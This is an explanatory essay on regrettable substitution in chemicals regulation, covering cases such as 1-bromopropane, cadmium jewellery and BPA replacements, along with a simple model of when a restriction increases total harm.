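# Regrettable substitution when regulation shifts use to less-studied products

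## What regrettable substitution is and how to tell when it has happened

Regrettable substitution is the replacement of a product known to be harmful with another that turns out to be as harmful or worse. The phrase comes from chemicals policy, where it usually describes manufacturers replacing a restricted ingredient with a similar one that the rule does not cover. People now raise the same worry about pesticides, e-cigarettes and rules on AI models.

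The solvent 1-bromopropane, or n-propyl bromide, is a standard example. According to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2015), firms increasingly adopted it in the late 1990s to replace methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, solvents that were known or suspected carcinogens. It was a drop-in replacement, meaning one that needs no redesign of the product or process. Within months of the switch, case studies of severe nerve damage among workers began to appear. The US National Toxicology Program later classed the chemical as "anticipated to be a human carcinogen", so it may also carry the hazard that firms were trying to avoid.

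One early field study, *Neurologic Abnormalities in Workers of a 1-Bromopropane Factory*, compared 23 women from a plant making the solvent with 23 workers of similar age from a beer factory. When researchers held a tuning fork to the foot, 15 of the exposed workers had a reduced sense of its vibration, compared with none of the brewery workers. The exposed women also had slower conduction in a sensory nerve of the leg and scored lower on memory tests. The study was small, and only the women hired after May 1999 had worked with 1-bromopropane alone, so an earlier chemical may account for part of the difference among the rest. These limits probably don't explain the whole difference in vibration sense.

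Other firms adopted the same solvent, 1-bromopropane, for different reasons. Some chose it as a "green" alternative to ozone-depleting solvents such as 1,1,1-trichloroethane. *Occupational safety and health, green chemistry, and sustainability* presents this choice as a case of environmental goals crowding out workers' health. Dry cleaners used it to replace perchloroethylene, their usual solvent, which is also a health hazard. According to *Perchloroethylene and Dry Cleaning*, 1-bromopropane was the only substitute that would run in existing machines with minor modifications, while the others required expensive new equipment. Its sellers promoted it as safer because it does spare the ozone layer, but that has no bearing on whether it harms nerves.

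2-Bromopropane, a close chemical relative, did comparable damage. According to *Multi‐organ carcinogenicity by inhalation exposure to 2‐Bromopropane in rats*, manufacturers used it to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting gases, and workers who used it in a Korean electronics factory developed ovarian failure, low or absent sperm counts and anaemia.

### The term and its definitions

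*Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (Chirsir, Palm and colleagues, 2024) traces the concept's first appearance in the literature to 2011, which can only be right for academic journals. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, was already using the phrase in January 2010 as something his readers might have heard before, in *Won't we ever stop playing whack-a-mole with "regrettable chemical substitutions"?*. He also complained that the chemical industry was "among the first to cry" regrettable substitution whenever authorities targeted a chemical without enough thought for what would replace it. The idea is older than the phrase. Cal/EPA's *California Green Chemistry Initiative* (2008) lists among the state's problems bans that ignore alternatives and "often create new problems". From early on, people who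 wanted more testing of chemicals and people who wanted fewer bans both used this observation to support their case.

The number of cases depends on the definition used. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, count a replacement only if it later proves equally harmful or brings new risks. Chirsir and colleagues also count a replacement that nobody has tested broadly enough, so a substitute that later passes every test would still have been regrettable until then. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes taking a risk on an untested product from a switch that turned out badly.

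Substitution can go wrong in two different ways, and Denison's post gives an example of each. In one, American food companies dropped diacetyl, an artificial butter flavouring that had severely damaged the lungs of popcorn-factory workers, and some switched to 2,3-pentanedione, a molecule with one more carbon atom. Very little was known about it. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) inspected a General Mills plant that had made the switch and found that 18% of workers had breathing patterns suggestive of lung disease, though none had symptoms like those of the popcorn workers. NIOSH advised against assuming that such compounds were safe.

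Makers of children's jewellery in China responded to American limits on lead by using cadmium. The Associated Press bought 103 pieces in late 2009 and found that 12% contained at least 10% cadmium, with one at 91%. Cadmium was already known to be a human carcinogen, and Chinese firms had used it in jewellery for the home market for years, but the American limits didn't cover it.

People often group these cases under one label, but they call for different remedies. Testing before sale might have caught the harm from 2,3-pentanedione. More testing would not have helped with cadmium, because its harm was already well known, and only a rule covering both metals would have worked. Zinc, which is close to nontoxic, was available all along. A smoker who had switched to e-cigarettes and returns to cigarettes when flavours disappear resembles the cadmium case, because the harms of cigarettes are already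 known.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people mix up in ordinary speech. Hazard is a substance's capacity to harm a body that takes in enough of it. Exposure is how much of the substance people take in, by what route and for how long. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm at the exposures people really have.

Diacetyl trimer, another diacetyl substitute, is three diacetyl molecules joined together. It evaporates much less readily than diacetyl, so factory workers are less likely to breathe it in. But when the popcorn pops, heat and moisture turn the trimer back into diacetyl, which the person opening the bag at home inhales. A comparison based only on factory exposure would favour the trimer and miss the exposure at home.

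Regulators disagree about which of these ideas should trigger a rule. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Subcommittee Holds Hearing to Obtain Business Perspectives on TSCA Reform* reports that chemical companies feared a bill that would allow restrictions based on hazard data alone and insisted that any assessment include exposure. They are right about measurement, because whether a substitute is worse depends on how people use it. But hazards can be compared in advance, while exposure data for a new product hardly exist before people start using it, so a regulator who waits for exposure data will usually be late.

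### How a rule on one product sends users to another

Most restrictions apply to a single substance, which officials prohibit or limit by name after gathering evidence on it, often for many years. An EU ban takes about 20 years, according to a European Environmental Bureau analysis cited in Food Packaging Forum's *Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle*. The manufacturer can then replace the substance with another chemical, redesign the product so that a different material does the job, or change the system so that nobody needs the function at all. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* describes these options and notes that companies have often preferred to swap one chemical for another because the other options are more complex and can cost more. Chirsir and colleagues explain that a molecule of similar structure tends to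 do the same job in the product and, for the same reason, is likely to have similar effects in the body.

The replacements available to a manufacturer depend on how the law treats products already on sale. Under premarket review, a company must show evidence to a regulator before it may sell something. Grandfathering exempts whatever was on the market when the law began. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 combined elements of both. The government reviewed most new chemicals during their development, but could control a chemical already in commerce only if officials could show an "unreasonable risk" (Denison, 2009, *Ten Essential Elements in TSCA Reform*). More than 60,000 existing chemicals stayed on sale with no requirement for testing. By 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency still lacked the assessments to decide whether many of them needed limits, according to congressional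 testimony (Stephenson, 2009, *Chemical Regulation*). A firm that needed a replacement quickly could therefore choose from many legal, familiar and largely unexamined chemicals, which was less trouble than introducing a new one.

European law has a subtler version of the same problem. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires more safety data as the annual volume of a substance rises, because regulators treat tonnage as a stand-in for exposure. Dosunmu and colleagues point out that a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or on harm to the developing foetus. Replacements are often sold in small volumes at first, so REACH requires the least testing while manufacturers are deciding whether to adopt them, and requires more only once the switch is well under way. This is one way a well-studied product can lose out to a rival merely because more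 is known about it, a disadvantage called the scrutiny penalty.

### Four questions to ask of any case

To say that a rule caused a regrettable substitution is to make several claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Did the rule move the use?** Sales figures, production volumes and records of use answer this, preferably from before and after the rule. It is easy to get wrong. General Mills and ConAgra gave up diacetyl after terrible publicity, with no ban in force. The jewellery tests have a different weakness, since a single round of shopping in 2009 cannot show how much cadmium the same shops were selling before the lead limits.

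2. **Was the substitute less studied at the time?** The evidence here is the state of the testing literature on the date of the switch, and hindsight has to be kept out of it. Rat studies showing that 1-bromopropane damages nerves and reproduction were still recent when the factory researchers examined their 23 women, and by then firms had been using the solvent for years and physicians had published four case reports. The answer is a clear yes for that solvent and a clear no for cadmium. Missing data is also one of the main causes of regrettable substitution in Europe that *Risk of Regrettable Substitution under EU REACH (2020)* identifies, along with the reluctance of parts of industry to accept strict hazard classifications.

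3. **Is the substitute as harmful or worse in use?** Toxicology supplies most of the answer, but it has to be joined to exposure. In New Jersey, inspectors found dry-cleaning shops where 1-bromopropane in the air exceeded the limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) then recommended by ACGIH, an American association of workplace-hygiene specialists. The likely reason was that shops were running the new solvent through old, leaky machines. The yardstick itself has moved since: *Occupational Exposures in Commercial Laundry and Dry Cleaning Industries* gives ACGIH's limit as 0.1 ppm, a hundredth of the old one, against 5 ppm in California and no federal limit at all. Sometimes the honest answer is that nobody knows yet. After a US ban on some phthalates (plastic softeners) in children's products, makers brought in structurally similar ones, which were still under investigation when *Project TENDR*,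 a consensus statement on chemicals and brain development, described the change.

4. **Did total harm rise compared with no rule?** Only population outcomes can settle this: illness, deaths or environmental damage, set against an estimate of what would have happened had the old product stayed in use. A comparison with the year before is not enough if use was already falling.

Case reports and one factory study show that 1-bromopropane injures people, and there is also strong evidence on how much it had been tested. The evidence is much weaker on whether switching to it left people worse off than they would have been without the rule. That comparison would also require counting the cancers avoided among workers who stopped breathing methylene chloride and trichloroethylene. Any drop in cancers would take decades to appear, and it may not be possible to measure.

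### When the substitute is worse and the rule still helps

A rule can reduce harm overall even if some users switch to a substitute that is more dangerous than the product it replaced, because other users redesign, cut back or stop.

Suppose a rule causes people to give up *Q* units of the restricted product, each of which did harm *h*. Let *s* be the displacement share, the fraction of that use which moves to the substitute, and let *r* be the relative harm, the substitute's harm per unit divided by the original's. The rule removes harm of *Q × h* and adds harm of *Q × s × r × h*, so the net change is

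*Q × h × (s × r − 1)*

Total harm rises only if *s × r* is greater than 1, where *s* is the share of the abandoned use that moves to the substitute and *r* is how harmful the substitute is relative to the original. This means the share that moves must exceed 1/*r*. In a hypothetical case where the substitute is twice as harmful as the original (*r* = 2), if 40% of the abandoned use moves to it, *s × r* is 0.8 and the rule still removes a fifth of the harm that the abandoned use was causing. If 60% moves, *s × r* is 1.2 and that harm increases by a fifth. If the substitute is exactly as harmful as the original, even a complete switch leaves total harm unchanged.

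This also explains why drop-in replacements cause so much trouble. They are the easiest to switch to, so *s* tends towards 1, and then the rule does more harm than good if the substitute is even slightly worse than the original.

The formula assumes that one unit of the substitute replaces one unit of the original, that harm grows in proportion to use, and that no one loses anything by going without the product. It also requires measuring all harms on a single scale, which is often the hardest part.

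The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, shows how hard it is to tell whether a substitution was regrettable. Industry replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer much less but still damage it, and the treaty later covered those too. Industry then turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which are harmless to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and an amendment restricted them. The replacements for hydrofluorocarbons last about six days in the air and break down almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent substance that is building up in drinking water and whose health effects are poorly understood. Chirsir and colleagues trace this sequence and call it burden shifting. They also report that world consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 2021 was 1.35% of its 1986 level.

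That figure measures use, so on its own it shows only that the treaty changed which products people used. Each generation of replacements damaged the ozone layer less than the one before, so we can safely conclude that the treaty reduced ozone damage. Whether it reduced total harm is harder to judge, because replacements also contributed to warming, contaminated water, and injured the nerves of workers using an "ozone-friendly" solvent. Keeping CFCs would look like the better choice only if those harms were estimated to be very large.

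## Why regulating on evidence can penalise the best-studied product

REACH's tonnage thresholds are one instance of a wider problem. An authority that restricts a product only once it has evidence of harm will mostly restrict products that somebody has studied. Unstudied rivals stay on sale, and some users of the restricted product will switch to them. This can happen even when officials act in good faith and read every study correctly.

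### How the penalty builds up

Two hypothetical plasticisers are equally toxic, and each causes four of the 40 kinds of damage that laboratories can test for. Scientists have run all 40 tests on the older chemical but only four, picked at random, on the newer one. The older chemical therefore has four known harms, while there is a 64% chance that the tests on the newer one found none. In that case, an official comparing the two files would see one dangerous chemical and one that looks safe, although every result in both files is accurate.

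In practice, testing isn't random, and the gap in evidence between chemicals tends to widen. Public funders pay for research on chemicals that already look suspicious, and companies pay for research that the law requires or that helps sell a product. A chemical with one worrying result therefore attracts more studies, while a little-used relative that has raised no concern attracts few.

Sweetman (2020), in *A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry*, notes that gathering enough evidence for a regulator to weigh has often taken more than ten years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began assessing trichloroethylene in the 1980s and did not expect to finish before 2010, according to *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report on how the agency judges risk. A substitute that comes into use at the end of such a process starts with almost no evidence on file. The rule may also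 not cover it, because, as Sweetman points out, regulators often leave out new substances, even very similar ones.

Much then depends on what officials assume when data are missing. Risk assessors call these assumptions defaults. One common default is that people may be ten times as sensitive to a chemical as laboratory animals are. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), written by a committee of the US National Academies at the EPA's request, drew attention to "missing defaults", assumptions that the agency made in practice without stating or defending them. In the one most important for substitution, the EPA, with few exceptions, treated chemicals that lacked both adequate human studies and adequate animal tests for cancer as though they posed no cancer risk worth regulating. The agency had no number to enter for these chemicals, and leaving them out of the calculation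 had the same effect as entering zero, even though it had not concluded that they were harmless.

The committee wanted the EPA to replace such implicit assumptions with explicit ones, for example by estimating an untested chemical's potency from its structure or from the range of potencies among tested chemicals. The National Academies had already used the phrase "missing defaults" in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which warned that without underlying principles the EPA could not decide consistently when to add a new default.

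Treating untested products as safe also gives their makers a reason not to test them. Suppose a company is considering a voluntary study that costs *c*. There is a probability *q* that the study will reveal a harm, which would cost the company *L* in lost sales, lawsuits and new restrictions. Otherwise the product gets a clean result, worth *G*. The study pays only if

*(1 − q) × G > q × L + c*

If regulators and customers already treat the untested product as harmless, a clean result gains the company almost nothing, so *G* is close to zero. Even a free study is then a bad investment if there is any real chance of an unfavourable result. *G* is rarely exactly zero, because some customers ask for data and a company may fear being sued for harms it should have looked for. But testing still offers little gain to a company that expects its product to pass, and a company with doubts has a lot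 to lose.

Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025, *Regrettable for whom?*) studied one such case, the replacement of older PFAS (a large family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals) by GenX in fluoropolymer production. They drew on interviews, lawsuits, newspaper articles, and company and regulatory documents. They argue that the gaps in data were "structurally produced" and allowed years of toxic emissions with little oversight or public knowledge. They also object to the word "regrettable" because it suggests an unlucky accident. Their evidence is qualitative, so it can show how data gaps arose in one industry but not how often such gaps determine which chemical a company picks.

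A restricted product may still be worse than the average untested one, since scientists often study a product heavily because there were good reasons to worry about it or because many people are exposed to it. The penalty for being well studied is most misleading when the substitute closely resembles the original, because the substitute may share the feature that caused the worry.

### Old risks and new ones

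The American lawyer Peter Huber described a related imbalance in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983). He observed that the law tends to handle established hazards by setting standards, so officials must show that something is dangerous before they can act. It handles new hazards by licensing, so the maker must show that the product is safe before selling it. Doubt therefore favours old products over new ones. Huber thought this perverse because new products are often safer than the ones they would replace, and delaying them keeps people exposed to the older danger. He wanted officials to compare a new risk with the old risk it would replace, instead of with no risk at all.

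Huber's complaint is compatible with the bisphenol and solvent cases, though it seems to point in the opposite direction. In those cases, the old product is well studied and the new one is treated more leniently. The difference lies in who must produce evidence. Under a strict licensing system, a new product must supply extensive evidence and compete with old products that never had to. Without serious licensing, decades of public concern have produced extensive evidence about the old product, while its new competitors have almost none. Either way, the burden falls on the product with more evidence about it, which need not be the more dangerous one.

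### Making missing data costly

Two existing policies try to correct this by putting companies at a disadvantage if they leave their products unstudied. Both raise *G*, the reward for a clean result, in the company's calculation.

A gentler policy is to add an extra safety factor for missing data. To set a toxicity reference value, the daily dose it judges to carry no appreciable risk, the EPA usually starts from the highest dose that did no harm in animals. It then divides by up to 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by up to 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If important studies are missing, it can divide by up to another 10. Suppose two chemicals both cause no harm to rats at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The well-studied one gets a limit of 0.1, while the other, which nobody has tested for effects on reproduction, gets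 0.01. Its maker can remove the extra factor by running the missing study. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 made a similar tenfold factor the default for protecting infants and children from pesticides, and the EPA may reduce it only if it has reliable data.

The safety factor applies only when the EPA sets a reference value, so it doesn't cover substitutes the agency never assesses. A factor of 10 may also be far more than the missing study would justify. Partly because of this factor, the EPA's 2021 reference value for GenX was stricter than the one then in force for PFOA, the chemical GenX had replaced.

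The tougher policy is the EU's principle of "no data, no market". Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a substance must supply safety data in order to sell it, so a company that refuses to test cannot sell the substance in the EU. In theory this removes almost all of the advantage of not testing, but in practice the principle has several gaps besides the limited data requirements at low tonnages.

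- **Small volumes.** The duty to register starts at one tonne a year for each company. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* explains how this can matter after a ban. Several replacements may share the market of one banned chemical, each in a smaller quantity, so that none of them triggers much testing.
- **Weak checks.** Dosunmu and colleagues point out that a registration lets a company keep selling once its file passes a check for completeness, which is not a judgement that the substance is safe. If officials later decide that a study in the file is unreliable, the public version of the file does not systematically show it. A company looking for a replacement may then rely on a study that the authorities have already rejected.
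- **Late deadlines.** Great Britain copied the principle when it left the EU but has repeatedly postponed the dates by which companies must hand over data on substances already registered in the EU. The UK government extended them in 2023 while it designed a cheaper registration model, leaving October 2026 as the date for the most hazardous substances. Draft regulations of 2026 would move the dates to between 2029 and 2031, the third extension, according to Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of environmental charities.

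EU pesticide law is stricter because it approves an active substance for a limited period, typically 7 to 15 years, and then requires a new evaluation. However, the EU has recently discussed ending routine renewals for many substances.

### REACH and the Stockholm Convention as causes of substitution

In a 2026 companion paper, *Watch your blind spot*, Dosunmu and colleagues went further and argued that the rules themselves contribute to bad substitutions. They looked at REACH and the Stockholm Convention, a treaty in force since 2004 that restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel long distances. They blamed a combination of patchy data on alternatives, separate laws that assess the same chemical differently, poor information flow between companies and regulators, and compliance deadlines that leave too little time to develop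 something better. On this account, a company facing a deadline will often pick the nearest legal chemical because a proper search would take longer than the law allows.

For their follow-up study of remedies, the same researchers used documents and interviews with 31 people, including nine from industry, seven from government and two from campaign groups. They found some interviewees through the recommendations of others, and they asked how regulation could be improved to reduce regrettable substitution, which assumes that regulation plays some part in it. The interviews can help explain how a rule might lead to a bad switch, but they can't be used to estimate how many switches turned out badly or how many of those would have happened anyway.

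There is better evidence that regulation changes which chemicals companies use. Dosunmu and colleagues cite a European Chemicals Agency survey in which nearly a fifth of companies replaced a chemical only after a restriction took effect, and others did so only after it appeared on an official list of substances of concern. Fewer named pressure from customers or their own sustainability plans. Dosunmu and colleagues' main remedy would directly address the scrutiny penalty by requiring early screening of any alternative to a restricted chemical, however little of it a company sells.

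*Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) uses patents to estimate the effect of the Stockholm Convention. The researchers started from the 12 pollutants that the treaty first covered and used a database of chemical structures and functions to find 283 possible substitutes. They then collected about 92,760 patent applications, filed between 1965 and 2014, that contained these substitutes. They used software to predict each chemical's toxicity from its structure, and labelled a patent "regrettable" if it contained at least one compound predicted to be both persistent and highly toxic. After 2004 the number of such patents rose by about 150% relative to a comparison group of safer patents in unrelated fields of technology, and the rise did not begin before the treaty.

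This is a serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without the rule, but it doesn't establish that the treaty pushed companies towards dangerous substitutes. Almost all of the patents, 92,544 of them, are classified as containing substitutes for chlordane, an insecticide used mainly against termites and crop pests. Yet Goodyear, the tyre manufacturer, holds more of the patents classified as regrettable than BASF does, and it is very unlikely to have been looking for a new insecticide. Many of these patents probably come from growing industries that happen to use related chemistry.

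Biggi and colleagues chose a comparison group from unrelated fields so that the treaty would not affect it, but a general boom in plastics or rubber chemistry would then look like an effect of the treaty. Patents for safer substitutes also increased over the period, and the rise in patents for regrettable ones was nearly as large in the United States, which has never ratified the Convention. American companies sell abroad, so the treaty could still have influenced them. Patents are also a poor measure of use, since companies never sell many of the things they patent.

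### Working out when a rule backfires

A rule multiplies the harm from the abandoned use by *s × r*, where *s* is the share of that use that moves to the substitute and *r* is the substitute's harm relative to the original product. The rule increases harm only if *s × r* is above 1. Suppose the substitute is three times as harmful (*r* = 3). If 40% of the abandoned use moves to it, *s × r* is 1.2 and harm rises by 20%. If only 20% moves, *s × r* is 0.6 and harm falls by 40%. Analysts who agree about the toxicology can still disagree about whether the rule helps, because they expect different amounts of substitution.

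Nobody knows *r* for an untested substitute, so the choice of default can determine the conclusion. Leaving the substitute out of the assessment is equivalent to setting *r* at zero, which makes every rule look like a complete success. Setting *r* at 1, on the reasoning that a close chemical relative is probably about as bad, also never predicts that a rule will increase harm, because *s* cannot exceed 1. Anyone who predicts an increase in harm is therefore claiming that the substitute could be worse than the original.

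Restricting a product can increase expected harm even if its substitute is probably no worse. Suppose scientists think the substitute is equally likely to be a tenth as harmful as the original, equally harmful or ten times as harmful. The median estimate is that the two are equally harmful, but the worst case raises the average to 3.7 times the original's harm. If 40% of use moves to the substitute and the rest stops, total harm falls by 96% in the first case and 60% in the second, but quadruples in the third. On average it rises by 48%, even though the restriction is more likely than not to reduce it.

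I invented those numbers, so I can't present them as typical. The real spread for a given pair of products may be much narrower.

A close chemical relative can even be far better than the substance it replaces. In Sweetman's example, detergent manufacturers in the 1960s replaced branched alkylbenzene sulfonates, which break down slowly, with linear ones that bacteria digest easily. This small change in the molecule's shape removed most of the environmental problem.

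Testing the substitute is valuable because the possible outcomes vary widely and an authority can reverse course. If it could spot the tenfold case and act on it within a year, the loss would be small. If this takes a decade or more, as it often has, people bear the full loss for most of that time.

The formula leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- **Lost benefits.** People who stop using the product altogether lose whatever it did for them. In the case above where *r* is 3 and 20% of use moves, the rule cuts harm by 40%. But the other 80% of use simply ends. If each unit of that use was worth half as much to people as the harm it did, the loss cancels the whole gain.
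- **Switching costs.** New equipment, retraining and failed products use up money that could have paid for safety elsewhere.
- **Lost knowledge.** Decades of study teach doctors what poisoning by the old product looks like and teach hygienists what level of exposure to allow. Much of that is no use for the new one. Workers who kept within ACGIH's old limit for 1-bromopropane, for example, were less safe than they had reason to think.
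- **Later improvements.** A rule can also create a market for something better than either product, which a calculation limited to today's substitutes will miss.

### The argument over side effects

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the standard form of this reasoning in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies. They call the danger a rule is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger the rule creates or increases a countervailing risk. They sort countervailing risks into four types, by whether they affect the same people as the target risk and whether they cause the same kind of harm. The chemical cases described earlier include all four types.

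| Type | People affected | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Popcorn workers' lungs, when 2,3-pentanedione replaced diacetyl |
| Risk substitution | Same | Different | Solvent workers facing nerve damage from 1-bromopropane in place of a cancer risk |
| Risk transfer | Different | Same | Diacetyl trimer, which moves the exposure from the factory to the home |
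| Risk transformation | Different | Different | An ozone-depleting solvent giving way to one that injures the workers who use it |

The *s × r* formula adds all of these together, so it can show an improvement when a rule has moved a danger from millions of people at slight risk to a few hundred workers at serious risk. Graham and Wiener's classification makes this shift visible. They wanted regulators to look for "risk-superior moves", which reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risk, rather than to do less.

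Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) that risk tradeoff analysis was lopsided in practice, because analysts searched for a rule's unintended harms and mostly ignored its unintended benefits. There is no reason in principle to count only one of them, and counting only the harms makes regulation look worse than it is.

The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol reduced warming, even though the hydrofluorocarbons used in their place are also greenhouse gases. CFC-12, once a standard refrigerant, traps several times as much heat per kilogram as HFC-134a, its usual replacement. An analyst who counted only the warming from hydrofluorocarbons would wrongly conclude that the phase-out increased warming.

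Rascoff and Revesz are right that regulators should count side benefits as well as side harms, and Graham and Wiener could accept this argument for fuller analysis. But it doesn't help with an untested substitute, because neither its side harms nor its side benefits are known.

The economist Albert Hirschman was suspicious of this style of argument. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he traced the objections to the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state, and found that opponents kept making the same three claims. They said that a reform would have the opposite of its intended effect (perversity), that it would change nothing (futility), or that it would endanger some earlier achievement (jeopardy). In the terms used here, perversity means that *s × r* is above 1 and futility that it is about 1. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but argued that people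 claim this far more often than it happens, and that side effects more commonly cancel part of a reform's benefit than all of it.

His book is a reason to ask anyone who gives such a warning for estimates of *s* and *r*, whether the rule concerns a solvent, an e-cigarette flavour or an AI model. It is not a reason to reject any particular warning, since a clichéd claim can still be true. The estimate of *r* will be hard to check for an untested substitute, because missing data can hide a real danger and also make it easy to exaggerate one.

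## Bisphenol A and its replacements: laboratory tests and human exposure

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a good case for trying to estimate relative harm, because laboratories have tested some of its replacements alongside it. Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic, and the epoxy resins that line food cans. Each BPA molecule has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom) at each end, which lets the molecules link into long chains. A little BPA escapes from the finished materials, especially when they are hot, and people swallow it with their food and drink.

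BPA also serves as a developer in the coating on the thermal paper used for till receipts. Heat from the printer makes the developer pass a proton to a colourless dye in the coating, and the dye then shows its colour (Müller, Enge and Simat, 2025, *Problematic substances in consumer's hands?*). BPA works well as a developer, but it is loose in the coating and rubs off on fingers.

Oestradiol, the main natural oestrogen, has a hydroxyl group at each end, as BPA does. The two molecules are similar enough that BPA fits, though poorly, into oestrogen receptors, the proteins through which the hormone acts. BPA is usually tens of thousands of times weaker than oestradiol at the receptors that switch genes on and off in the cell nucleus. Other oestrogen receptors sit in the cell's outer membrane and trigger faster responses, and in some experiments BPA has been as strong as oestradiol there.

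Bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF) have the same two ends as BPA and differ only in the short bridge between them. This similarity makes them drop-in replacements for BPA, but also makes them likely to act on oestrogen receptors.

### How products became "BPA-free"

Publicity and company decisions preceded many of the rules. A major American maker of receipt paper began replacing BPA with BPS in 2006, according to *Urinary Concentrations of Bisphenol A and Three Other Bisphenols in Convenience Samples* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2015). In April 2008 Canada announced that it would ban BPA in baby bottles, and that month Walmart and the bottle maker Nalgene said they would drop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for BPA in baby bottles only in 2012. The agency granted a petition from the chemical industry's trade association on the ground that manufacturers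 had already abandoned the use, and made no finding that the bottles were unsafe.

European governments relied more on law. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* lists the main steps. The EU banned BPA in infant feeding bottles from June 2011, and France passed a law in 2012 banning it from all food packaging. In 2018 the EU lowered the limit on how much BPA may pass from plastic into food, from 0.6 to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. Its restriction on BPA in thermal paper took effect in January 2020.

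A "BPA-free" label means only that one chemical is absent. Some manufacturers moved to a different plastic, but others used BPS, including in baby bottles. Regulatory reports and scientific papers name more than 300 substances as possible alternatives to BPA, and manufacturers of can coatings rarely disclose which ones they use.

### Tests on cells and animals

In *Bisphenol S and F*, Rochester and Bolden (2015) searched two databases for all studies up to June 2014 of how BPS or BPF affects living things. They worked at The Endocrine Disruption Exchange, a non-profit group concerned with hormone-disrupting chemicals. From 1,370 search results, they kept 25 studies that used only cells or other test-tube systems and seven that used animals. Hundreds of laboratory studies and nearly 100 studies of people had already examined BPA.

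Seventeen of the studies tested BPA and a substitute in the same assay, which allowed a direct comparison. Many of these assays use human breast-cancer cells that multiply or glow when their oestrogen receptors are active, and researchers measure how much of a chemical produces a given response. A potency ratio of 1 means the substitute is as potent as BPA.

BPF averaged 1.07 times the potency of BPA, with results from 0.10 to 4.83, and BPS averaged 0.32 times, with results from 0.01 to 0.90. Rochester and Bolden concluded that both were about as hormonally active as BPA. That is a fair description of BPF, although three high results out of 17 raise its average and the median is 0.64. It fits BPS less well, since the median is about 0.2 and BPS was less than a tenth as potent as BPA in four of 18 assays.

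BPS came closer to BPA in two tests on membrane receptors, at 0.43 and 0.71, but the same two researchers ran both, using the same line of pituitary cells. Another group found that BPS and BPF raised progesterone levels in cells but BPA did not. A substitute can therefore have effects that BPA does not, and a comparison limited to BPA's known effects would miss them.

The animal studies mostly used high doses. Young rats injected with BPS for three days had heavier uteruses, a standard sign of oestrogen exposure, but the lowest dose was 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, 5,000 times the daily intake of BPA that European regulators considered tolerable in 2015. More worryingly, zebrafish kept for three weeks in water containing BPS laid fewer eggs and more of their embryos were malformed, with some effects appearing at half a microgram per litre.

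A receptor assay can show that a chemical sets off a response in a cell, but not that the response leads to disease or that enough of the chemical reaches the same cells in a person. Rochester and Bolden acknowledged that nobody knew whether a compound half as potent as BPA in cell tests would have half the effect in the body. They graded the animal studies for bias but not the cell studies, which supply all the potency ratios.

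*‘Safe’ BPA Substitutes Tied To Infertility, Fetal Harm, Review Finds* (Ferdinand, 2026) describes a later review of human, animal and laboratory studies, published in February 2026. The reviewers also concluded that BPS, BPF and a third relative, BPAF, can interfere with the same hormone systems as BPA. It was a narrative review, which does not require a fixed search or rules for choosing studies, so it adds less evidence than its long list of harms might suggest.

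There is much less evidence on newer substitutes. Mhaouty-Kodja, Zalko and colleagues (2024) examined six that European regulators had prioritised, including BPAP, BPZ and BPS-MAE, in *A critical review to identify data gaps and improve risk assessment*. They describe the potential toxicity of such alternatives as largely unknown. Manufacturers have started using them as governments move to regulate BPS and BPF.

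### How much reaches the blood

The gut absorbs nearly all of a swallowed dose of BPA, but the gut wall and liver attach a sugar or sulphate group to most of it before it reaches the general circulation, which stops it acting as an oestrogen. According to *Bridging the life-course exposome approach with a life-cycle perspective*, the free, active form usually makes up less than 1% of the BPA in the blood.

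Much more BPS than BPA seems to reach the bloodstream in active form after being swallowed. *Are BPA Substitutes as Obesogenic as BPA?* describes an experiment on piglets in which 57% of a swallowed dose of BPS did so, compared with 0.5% for BPA. A later study in people estimated 62% for BPS. The body also takes longer to clear BPS than BPA.

These figures could reverse the ranking from the cell tests. If BPS is about a third as potent as BPA but 114 times as much of it reaches the blood, a microgram of swallowed BPS delivers about 36 times as much oestrogenic activity as a microgram of BPA. Even at the lowest potency measured for BPS, 0.01 relative to BPA, the two would be roughly equal.

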